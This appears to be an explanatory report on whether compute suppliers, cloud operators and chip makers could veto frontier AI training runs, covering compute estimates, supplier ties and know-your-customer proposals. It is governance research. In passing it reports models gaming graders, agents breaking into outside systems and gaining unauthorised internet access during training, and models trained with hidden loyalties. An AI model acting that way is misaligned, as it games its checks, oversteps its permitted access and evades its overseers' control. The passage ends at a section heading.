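# Compute suppliers and chip licensing as an outside veto on frontier AI training runs

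## What would an outside veto over a training run be?

An outside veto over a training run is an independent party's power to stop an AI company from starting or continuing the long computation that produces a new model. Most candidates to hold it are firms that already help supply the company's computing power by making the chips, owning the buildings or renting out the machines. In a more technical version, the chips run at full speed only with digital signatures from the people who hold the veto. One reason to want such a veto is the fear that an AI company's leaders, or a few employees with the right access, could train a powerful model to serve themselves.

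### Training runs and the machines behind them

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start close to random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next piece of that text, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights further to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model for users is called inference and is separate from training.

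During training, the lab saves copies of the model's weights, known as checkpoints, and can resume training from any of them. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, noticed that a model had begun to game its graders. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Stopping a run does not erase the checkpoints the lab has already saved.

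The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An AI chip, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, can do very many of these at once, and a good one peaks at roughly 10^15 per second. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. One chip at its peak speed would need nearly 16,000 years to do that. Labs therefore use clusters of tens of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange their corrections to the model's weights over a very fast network.

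Take a cluster of 100,000 chips. No chip reaches its peak for long, since it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so assume 40% utilisation. The run then takes:

5×10^26 FLOP ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4) = 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

This calculation is an illustration, not an account of how Grok 4 was trained. Epoch AI separately estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or about 102 days on 100,000 of them. Together, the two Epoch figures imply more useful work per chip than the 40% assumed above. Epoch warns that its numbers are very uncertain because it relied on vague public statements from xAI. The order of magnitude matters most here, and it is months of work for a machine of this size.

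This calculation helps estimate what a small group could do in secret. The run takes 72 days with 200,000 chips, but four years with 10,000, a tenth of the original cluster. Anyone who wants a frontier model soon therefore needs most of a very large cluster, which is hard to overlook. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Under its assumptions about power use, 100,000 H100s draw nearly 130 megawatts throughout the run.

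Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a frontier run that starts in late 2026 is probably several times larger than the worked example and uses a larger cluster. Any rule that applies above a fixed amount of compute (a compute threshold) will also cover more and more models. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP. If the trend continues, about 30 models will have passed that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, counting only notable models that their makers have announced. A gatekeeper could examine 30 runs closely but would need a large organization to do the same for 200.

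The word "run" is also ambiguous. Published compute figures normally refer to the final run that produces the model, but labs do a great deal of experimenting before it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run, but probably more in total when experiments are included. A gate that applies only to final runs would not cover the compute used in experiments.

### The chain from factory to lab

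A chip passes through several companies before it is used for training. A designer such as Nvidia designs the chip, orders it from a manufacturer and sells it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. A data centre owner provides the building, electricity and cooling. A cloud operator rents out the installed machines, by the hour or under contracts lasting years. The frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models, decides what to compute.

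Each of these parties can withhold something a training run needs. TSMC could decline to make chips and Nvidia could decline to sell them, but both would be acting long before anyone knew which run a given chip would serve, and cancelling later orders would not take back chips already delivered. The data-centre owner can cut the power and the cloud operator can close the account much closer to the time of the run, and either can refuse one customer without affecting the rest.

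The chain is often shorter than this. Google designs its own chips, runs a cloud business and trains its own models. Some labs own their clusters outright. In the worked example, xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, its own supercomputer in Memphis, so no outside owner could have refused it the compute. Still, chips are used by companies other than their owners often enough that Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of ownership and use. It added the estimates of use with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

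An outside veto could work through hardware because compute is easier to withhold than the other ingredients of a model, data and algorithms, which people can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that compute is physical, so its holder can keep others from using it. Frontier training also needs a lot of compute, large installations are easy to detect, outsiders can measure the amount, and few companies have it. The board describes a scheme under discussion among computer scientists in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The compute provider would check for that notification before giving the developer access to a large block of machines.

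This scheme is close to an outside veto but isn't one. The provider verifies only that a notice exists. Giving anyone the power to refuse a training run after reading the notice would also require a licensing system for developers, which the board says such a scheme could make possible.

### The threat from inside the lab

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help. A general planning a coup needs soldiers to follow him and officials to keep the ministries running afterwards, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems can do their work, the plotters need fewer people, and society loses the protection those possible refusals provided.

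The three authors worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to whoever heads an institution, systems with hidden loyalties that ordinary testing does not reveal, and a small group having exclusive access to much stronger AI than anyone else. Hidden loyalty bears most directly on training, because someone has to train it into the model. A veto over training runs would not stop a group from secretly using a finished model, because the group would not need to train anything.

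The case for a veto held by a party outside the company is strongest when the insider behind a training run is the chief executive, because internal controls are weakest then. The managers work for the chief executive, who may also be able to change the access rules, and the project can look like any other to the staff. A handful of engineers who try to divert a cluster for a project their company never approved have to get past managers, access controls and colleagues who wonder where the chips went. A competent company can deal with most of this by itself.

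Unfortunately, this is also the case in which the outsider has the least evidence. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP for a commercial product and a run of the same size for a model with a hidden loyalty to its makers could use the same chips for the same 145 days, and the outsider couldn't tell them apart from the electricity bill. A compute supplier that wanted to stop the second kind would need other evidence, such as proof that the lab's board or an independent auditor had examined the plan and agreed to it.

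### Keeping a weapon and commanding it

Democracies have faced a version of this problem with their armed forces, and part of their answer was that the people who supply or keep a weapon need not be the people who command it.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the United States put its atomic bombs in the custody of a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces planned the missions and flew the aircraft, but they needed an order from the president to get the bombs. In 1948 they asked for custody, and President Truman refused. But in 1951, during the Korean War, he released a few weapons to the Air Force, and over the following decade most of the stockpile moved into military hands, largely because commanders wanted weapons they could use at short notice.

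The second example kept this separation without a civilian vault. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. Soldiers held the weapons but could not arm them without a code from higher up. Proposed licensed chips would work in much the same way, because they would need a valid signature from outside to run at full speed.

The comparison has limits. Custody and codes protected the president's authority against people lower down but could not restrain the president. An outside veto on training has to restrain the person at the top of the lab, which is considerably harder. It also has to act during production, whereas the Commission held finished bombs. Still, the history shows that one party can physically hold a thing while another decides on its use, and that such an arrangement comes under pressure as soon as speed matters.

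### Five tests for a gatekeeper

Whether a given company or agency could really hold an outside veto comes down to five conditions.

1. It must see the run. At a minimum it has to know that a large training run is about to start and who is behind it, and against the insider threat it would also need some evidence about the purpose.
2. It must be able to refuse. It needs a physical or technical means of withholding compute, and a contract and a legal position that let it use those means.
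3. It must be independent of the lab. A supplier that owns shares in the lab, or would lose its largest customer by refusing, passes this test only in part.
4. It must be hard to bypass. A refusal achieves little if the lab can take its run to another supplier, to its own cluster or to another country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names the renting of data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions as a way around some hardware-based checks.
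5. It must be answerable for its refusals. Somebody has to be able to demand reasons and overturn a bad decision, since a company that can stop any lab's work at will is itself a concentration of power.

A party can do well on some of these and still be useless. The local electricity company, for example, would notice a new load of 130 megawatts, can disconnect a customer, and normally has no stake in the lab. But it cannot tell training from inference, and the lab may be able to do without it. Epoch AI reports that xAI's cluster appears to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines while it trained Grok 4, so cutting the grid connection would have changed little.

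### Vetoes, reports and shutdowns

Two other kinds of control resemble a veto but work differently. The first, a reporting duty, requires a lab or its supplier to tell somebody about a run. The report may lead to questions or a later court case, but the run goes ahead in the meantime. Reports can inform a gatekeeper, but they don't give it the power to refuse a run.

An emergency shutdown stops a computation after something has gone wrong. OpenAI has built one for its own research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors check the models' actions during RL training and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of surfacing worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is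 false. The monitors look for misbehaviour by the model, such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. They might never flag a run that does what a dishonest executive wants, and the people who respond to the alerts are that executive's employees.

A veto before the start reverses the default, so nothing runs until the gatekeeper consents. In the worked example, a lab shut down on day 100 keeps checkpoints that contain more than two thirds of the training and can finish the run wherever it finds the chips, while a lab refused on day zero has nothing from the run. A middle course is permission that expires every few weeks unless the gatekeeper renews it. The gatekeeper then controls whether a run continues as well as whether it starts, but the lab still keeps the checkpoints up to the last renewal.

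### Who decides today

The frontier labs stopped or delayed training several times in 2026, and each time the decision was their own.

The first pauses followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had halted for two weeks RL training on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was keeping its largest planned RL run on hold. It restarted the large run on 28 August after adding new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The hacking abilities of the Astra model had added to the company's concern. The US government learned from OpenAI that Astra's release would be delayed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI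 had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans.

OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October. In a 2026 pilot review, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

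Anthropic had its own incidents over the summer, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic said it responded by suspending the riskier parts of its RL training on unreleased models for several weeks, and that it had resumed most of that work by the end of August. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January.

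ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

These episodes are decent evidence that a lab can delay a frontier run for weeks and survive. Two weeks is about a tenth of the time in the worked example. Amodei called his six-week delay "substantial", given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a gatekeeper who took that long over every application would place a real burden on labs.

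The pauses offer very little protection against insiders. The labs could see and stop their own runs, but they fail the test of independence by definition, and a leader who meant to misuse a model would not call a pause. Promises made in advance have the same weakness. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models that outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled that commitment back in February 2026, according to Axios.

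Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which it says means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, from pacing across the industry, which it says needs coordination with government and should be verifiable. ABC News reports that Amodei's November essay went further and called for slowing AI down by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Blocking training against a lab's will requires someone outside the lab to have some control over the hardware.

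## Which labs train on machines that someone else owns?

Two of the five largest American AI labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, train mostly on machines owned by outside cloud operators. Their biggest suppliers are often their investors, their competitors, or both. The other three labs, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), belong to parent companies that own large clusters.

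### Owners, operators and chips

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute each lab was using at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the combined peak speed of the lab's chips. The site sizes below are working capacity in November 2026, taken from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The table lists the large sites that serve each lab, because labs rarely disclose where a particular training run takes place and a big site can host many jobs at once.

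| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Who owns or runs the main sites | Chips | Ties to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Outside cloud companies; Oracle runs the machines at Stargate Abilene (824 MW) | Mostly Nvidia, some rented Google TPUs, its own design on the way | Microsoft is a large shareholder; Nvidia reportedly backs a planned lease |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon at New Carlisle (1,037 MW); Google, Microsoft and SpaceX elsewhere | Amazon Trainium, Google TPU, Nvidia, AMD | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are investors |
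| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google | Mostly Google TPU | Part of Google, which also rents from SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta | Mostly Nvidia | Part of Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX at Colossus 2 (946 MW) | Nvidia | Part of SpaceX, which rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic |

The compute figures are rough, especially for Google and Meta, because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between the lab and other uses. Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million.

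OpenAI once had to use Microsoft's cloud. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft kept about 27% of the company but gave up its right of first refusal over new computing contracts, so OpenAI can add suppliers freely. OpenAI began renting Google's chips in 2025, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips*. An unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) says it now intends to buy some as well. In June 2026, Hsiao's *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* described the lab as moving from building data centres to renting them.

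Much more is public about Anthropic, because its October 2026 IPO filing had to describe its contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the capacity idle.

Anthropic's suppliers have also invested in it. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists that deal and one from April 2026, in which Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and that Google can tie $30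 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

These stakes give the investors little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners are the main holders of a class of shares that normally carries no votes. If Amazon or Google wanted to stop an Anthropic training run, it would have to do so as a supplier.

### Labs that rent from their rivals

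Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all rent computing power from companies that train competing models. Anthropic and OpenAI rent from Google, and Anthropic and Google rent from SpaceX.

By 2026 Colossus 1, where xAI had trained Grok 4, held more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg account summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). So SpaceX rented the whole site to Anthropic, a rival, for $1.25 billion a month. The two companies have since signed further deals, which *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything.

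In May, Musk described SpaceX's original arrangement with Anthropic for Colossus as a 180-day lease that either side could then end with 90 days' notice. He said the short term had been SpaceX's idea and that, if compute became scarce, "we might need it back at some point", as CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reports.

Musk, who owns a rival lab, can therefore already take a large block of machines away from Anthropic without giving a reason. But the reason he had in mind was his own need for chips, and the arrangement doesn't require him to consider whether Anthropic is training something dangerous.

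### How independent is the supplier?

A lab comes closest to passing the independence test when it rents at arm's length from a company that owns no shares in it and has no competing model. Nscale and Lambda, two specialist cloud companies with contracts to supply Anthropic, at least have no frontier model of their own. But both have a strong financial reason not to refuse a training run. Tom's Hardware values the Nscale contract at up to $44.6 billion and the Lambda contract at about $41.3 billion. Anthropic can leave the Nscale deal if the company misses its targets for making machines available, and a refusal would probably count as a missed target unless the contract or the law allowed it.

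Companies of this kind also tend to borrow heavily to buy their chips. CoreWeave, one of the largest, owed $846 million in interest for the third quarter of 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*. With that much debt, it would be risky for a manager to turn away a major customer on a suspicion.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it another reason to keep supplying the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion earlier in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so a stake at the 12% cap would have been worth about $116 billion, though Amazon may hold less. That maximum is close to the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon as a customer, and refusing to supply Anthropic would endanger both amounts.

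Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute but also sell competing AI products, which gives them a reason to keep compute for themselves. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn enough about its business to compete with it better. Forlini (2026) quotes the warning in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* and adds that all three are also Anthropic's customers.

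So the same supplier has a financial reason to approve a dangerous run and a competitive reason to block a harmless one. If Google refused Anthropic a cluster, an outsider couldn't tell which motive was behind the decision, or whether safety was a factor. Requiring evidence from an independent auditor would help, because the supplier would have to justify its decision with more than its own judgement. The wider danger that suppliers abuse this power depends on who supervises them.

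When a lab's parent company owns the cluster, the supplier is another department, which can still refuse the lab compute. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that DeepMind cannot use a large part of Google's compute because Google rents it to other firms or uses it elsewhere in the business. Google decides the split, and DeepMind has to work with the share it gets.

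But the person who makes that decision ultimately answers to the same chief executive as the head of the lab. An in-house cloud division's veto is therefore an internal control, like a rule that the accounts department must countersign large payments. It could catch a DeepMind team that tried to take 100,000 chips for an unapproved project. It would do almost nothing to stop Google's chief executive, who could overrule or replace the head of the cloud division. At SpaceX, Musk runs the company that owns both the cluster and the lab. Any scheme that relies on cloud operators needs separate rules for in-house providers, or it will miss three of the five labs in the table.

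### When one refusal is enough

Suppose a lab can carry out its run at any of several suppliers. Then the run goes ahead unless all of them refuse.

Anthropic has contracts to rent capacity from at least six companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. If each could host a certain bad run, all six would have to refuse to stop it, because the lab could go to any supplier that accepted. If each independently had a 90% chance of spotting the run and refusing, the chance of stopping it would be 0.9^6, or about 53%. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of stopping it would be below 2%.

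This result depends heavily on the assumption that the six decide independently. If they shared their information, or if one government order bound them all, they would act more like a single gatekeeper and the 90% figure would hold. A veto spread over competing suppliers therefore needs a common rule, or at least a way for one supplier to learn that another has refused.

A supplier is more likely to stop a training run when only one cluster can handle it. A single refusal then has the full 90% chance of stopping the run until the lab finds or builds a replacement.

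Real labs fall somewhere between the two. The run on 100,000 H100s in the earlier worked example would have used about 6% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and 8% of Anthropic's. A lab of that size can probably find room for such a run in more than one place. Anthropic has also spent years on software that spreads its work across suppliers and chip types, and it treats its compute as a single pool for training, research and customers.

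This makes it hard for a supplier to refuse only the training. If Amazon refused one run but kept providing its other services, Anthropic could move some customer traffic from Google's machines to Amazon's and use the freed Google machines for the run. To have much effect, Amazon would have to refuse Anthropic a large part of its service, which would hurt Amazon and the people who use Claude much more.

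For the very largest runs, however, a lab has few sites to choose from, and its rivals use most of them. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX, and Abilene, which serves OpenAI, next after New Carlisle. It finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a refusal by all five would have left 29% in other hands. But a lab needs many suitable chips on a fast network, free of other customers, to train a model. Despite having more than 220,000 chips, Colossus 1 made a poor training cluster because it mixed several types. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic said it would use the site mainly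 to serve its customers.

### How long does it take to move?

A supplier's refusal delays a training run only until the lab can restart it elsewhere. If the lab already rents suitable machines from another company, it has to copy its data and checkpoints to them, clear off other work, and adapt its software to any difference in chips. Labs don't publish how long this takes, but a few weeks seems a reasonable guess if the chips are the same type, and longer if they aren't.

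Renting new capacity normally takes far longer. According to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), Anthropic says it buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and it has struggled to get enough from the big cloud companies even with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. Colossus 1 was an exception because the machines were already running and their owner had little use for them. Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits immediately after signing. A lab facing a refusal might find a similar deal, but it couldn't plan on finding one.

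Building a new cluster takes between four months and two years. xAI installed the first 100,000 chips of Colossus 1 in about 122 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX's Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). That was unusually fast, and xAI put the machines in an existing factory. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites typically go from empty land to operation in a little under two years.

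A single refusal could therefore delay a lab by a few weeks if it has a good alternative, and by four months to two years if it doesn't. The longer delay would be a serious obstacle in an industry where Amodei regards six weeks as substantial. It might also give a board, an auditor or a court enough time to find out what the run was for.

However, a supplier that relies on the ordinary exit terms in its contract may act too late. SpaceX and Anthropic have two current agreements. Either side can give notice from January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, worked out these dates from the two companies' filings. A 145-day run starting in mid-November 2026 would finish around 9 April. Even if SpaceX objected on the first day, the earlier exit would return its machines at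 about the time the model was ready.

A lab could complete 62% of a 145-day training run during a 90-day notice period. To stop a run, a supplier needs the right to suspend service immediately. Whether cloud contracts include that right is a separate question.

### The escape through ownership

A lab can avoid depending on a cloud operator by buying or building its own cluster. xAI did this with Colossus 1, which it launched in 2024. Anthropic is moving partly in the same direction with a programme called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to account for a growing share of its compute spending.

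Anthropic wants to save money in the long run and depend less on companies that compete with it. The lab's leaders could give the same ordinary reasons for building its own cluster if they wanted to escape an outside veto, and neither investors nor staff would find that odd. This option is open mainly to leaders, since a few rogue engineers could not hide a billion-dollar cluster from the finance department.

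Replacing a cloud operator takes time, and the lab still needs other suppliers. Under Anthropic Direct, outside partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease what it needs from them. Anthropic also leases TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google make them, for about $161.2 billion over five years, and Broadcom is prepared to lend it up to $42 billion. Anthropic would therefore depend on a landlord, an equipment lessor and a large creditor instead of a cloud operator. These may be the same firms as before, since Google and Amazon are also offering finance.

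OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom's help. According to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips in SB Energy*, it may install about 300 megawatts of these chips in a data centre that it would lease from SB Energy, which SoftBank controls. No cloud operator could then cut off OpenAI's access to those chips, but SB Energy could presumably still shut OpenAI out of the building or cut the power.

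A landlord can stop a training run but knows even less than a cloud operator about what the tenant is computing. If the lab also buys the building, there is no longer a landlord who can stop the run.

The owner of a cluster still needs electricity, replacement parts and, if it wants to keep up, new chips. Power is the most immediate of these dependencies, because a power company can in principle disconnect a running cluster within minutes. The owner can generate its own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, but legal action can sometimes shut down the generators. In July 2026 a lawsuit sought a court order to make SpaceX shut down the turbines that power Colossus 2, alleging that it was running them without the necessary permits. TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* described a shutdown order as likely, but noted that the court might give SpaceX time to comply.

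Such a case can stop a training run only as a side effect, because the court would be deciding whether SpaceX had permission to burn gas. A company with the required permits could train whatever it liked.

Refusing power to an unbuilt site is slower but harder to get around. Anthropic lists delayed grid connections, permits, lawsuits and shortages of chips and equipment among the risks to its data-centre plans, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Any of these could delay a new cluster for months, but they wouldn't interrupt a run on a cluster that already has its machines and power.

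### Refusing to sell the next chip

Nvidia could stop selling to a lab it distrusted, but ordinary chips keep working after the sale. In the worked example, a lab with 100,000 installed chips would still finish its training run in 145 days, and could then start another.

A ban on spare parts would not change this much. Even under assumptions that favor the gatekeeper, with 10% of the chips failing every year and no replacements, the lab would lose about 4% of its chips in 145 days, and the run would take a few days longer. After two years, the cluster would be 19% smaller but still very large.

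A ban on sales puts pressure on a lab because other labs' clusters keep growing. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a frontier run that starts a year after the ban would take 725 days on the same 100,000 chips. The ban can therefore leave a lab behind the frontier within a year or two, which is too late if the concern is a model the lab is already training.

A lab that Nvidia refused to supply could turn to AMD, Google's TPUs or a chip of its own. These alternatives would take time to arrive, since AMD says demand already exceeds supply and OpenAI's chip programme with Broadcom runs to 2029. Nvidia also has commercial reasons not to refuse. Its chief executive says OpenAI has committed to 12 gigawatts of computing infrastructure by 2030, and Fakti.bg reports estimates that companies backed by Nvidia could provide about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue next year.

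A refusal further up the supply chain, by TSMC, would be harder to avoid. Most designers of advanced AI chips rely on its factories, so a lab could hardly get around the refusal by switching designers. But TSMC is also further removed from any particular training run. The chips it refused to make might not have started work in a data center for another year, on a project the lab might not have thought of yet. And because TSMC sells mostly to chip designers, it would have to persuade them to withhold finished chips from one lab, or else cut off many other buyers as well.

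Chip makers could have a say over installed machines only if the chips needed their continuing permission to run. Such a lock would let chip makers block training runs quickly rather than slowly, provided that the chip's owner could not remove it.

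## What can a cloud operator see, and can it refuse?

A cloud operator can usually tell when a customer is running a very large computation and can estimate the total compute fairly well. With the right measurements, it can probably also tell training from inference. It has almost no way of knowing what a model is for. The operator could cut off the machines within minutes, but its contract may not allow that, and the customer may be worth billions of dollars to it.

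### Four jobs for the operator

Much of the thinking about cloud operators as gatekeepers goes back to two papers. The broader one, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), compares operators with banks and airlines, which already have to check their customers' identities and turn some of them away. It gives operators four jobs: securing the models on their machines, keeping records, verifying what their customers are doing and enforcing the rules.

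Security means guards and locks, up-to-date firmware and well-run firewalls. Heim and colleagues think a careful operator can keep out opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers. This job matters least for an outside veto, because the insiders a veto is meant to stop already have legitimate access.

Record keeping is the easiest, since operators need most of the records for billing and maintenance anyway. Operators know who rented which chips and for how long. These records could help an investigator trace a dangerous model back to the company that trained it, though they don't stop anything by themselves.

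A cloud operator can estimate how much compute a large customer has used, and it can probably establish the customer's identity and recognise large-scale pretraining and inference. But it can't check details such as the training data without reading the customer's files, which its contracts normally forbid.

Enforcement by closing an account is technically simple because the operator controls both the building and the software that grants access. The operator could also limit how many chips a customer can use, or slow the customer's work during an investigation. In 2024, operators could not pick out one model and switch it off without looking at the customer's code or data.

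The paper comes closest to an outside veto when it combines the last two jobs. The combination resembles the notification scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, except that the operator could also withhold compute until the lab proved it had any required approval.

### Know your customer

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already worked out the identity checks in some detail. They borrowed the idea from banking, where know-your-customer checks help to catch money launderers. The US government would set a compute threshold, at first around the amount used to train the largest models of the time, and review it regularly. For customers above the threshold, the operator would have to:

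1. Identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25% of it.
2. Check these details against government registries.
3. Ask in general terms what the compute is for, and whether the customer will sublet any of it.
4. Monitor total use, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reaches the threshold without having passed the checks, the operator ends its access.
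5. Compare the customer with high-risk profiles written by the government, such as companies under sanctions or with unexplained funding, and report any match.
6. Keep records of whom it supplied and whom it refused, and pause or stop supply if the government orders it to.

In the worked example of 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, a customer would reach half of a 10^26 FLOP threshold after about 14 days, 80% after 23 days and the threshold itself after 29 days, a fifth of the way through the 145-day run. Egan and Heim expect operators to find out sooner, because a customer who wants thousands of chips normally has to negotiate with the sales team first.

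The scheme is well suited to catching a foreign military that hides behind a shell company, but it does much less to guard against a frontier lab's own leaders. Amazon knows who Anthropic is, and a chief executive with bad intentions would pass every identity check. Only the third step concerns the customer's purpose, and Egan and Heim concede that an operator would struggle to verify the customer's answer.

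Banking also shows that firms may ignore reporting rules that aren't backed by penalties. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

The US government soon adopted part of the proposal. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make American operators identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. The department proposed rules in January 2024, but President Trump rescinded the order a year later. The order did not require an operator to stop a customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later. Researchers have made more progress on the technical half of the proposal, and published serious tests of it in 2026.

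### What the operator can measure

The table condenses the inventory that Heim and colleagues made of the signals available to an operator.

| Signal | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved and how they connect | Whether the customer could train a frontier model at all | Hardly, since the operator sets up the machines |
| Hours of use | An upper limit on total compute | Hardly, since the bill depends on it |
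| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and possibly on what kind of task | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Network traffic between machines | Which machines are working on the same job | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost |
| Activity of chip cores and memory | Finer detail about the type of work | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost |
| Code, data and training settings | What the model is learning | The operator normally cannot look |

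Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial operators and found that they often already collect the network and chip measurements to improve their service. But some customers rent "bare metal" machines and control all the software on them. The operator then has trouble getting readings from inside the machine, though it still runs the network and the power supply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions network switches as another place to take the measurements.

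The first two rows are enough for a rough estimate of total compute. For 100,000 chips reserved for 145 days, it is:

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 1.25×10^7 seconds = 1.25×10^27 FLOP.

This figure is a ceiling because it assumes full utilisation. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the total would be about 3.8×10^26 to 6.3×10^26 FLOP. The operator can already tell that the customer has probably passed 10^26 FLOP, because the chips would have to average less than 8% of their peak to stay below it. Direct measurements of chip activity would narrow the range.

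An operator can't tell from a customer's total compute use whether it went to one frontier training run, a hundred experiments or several months of answering users' questions. Egan and Heim note that a lab may use two to four times as much compute in developing a model as in the training run. To separate these uses, the operator has to work out what kind of task the chips are running.

### Telling training from inference

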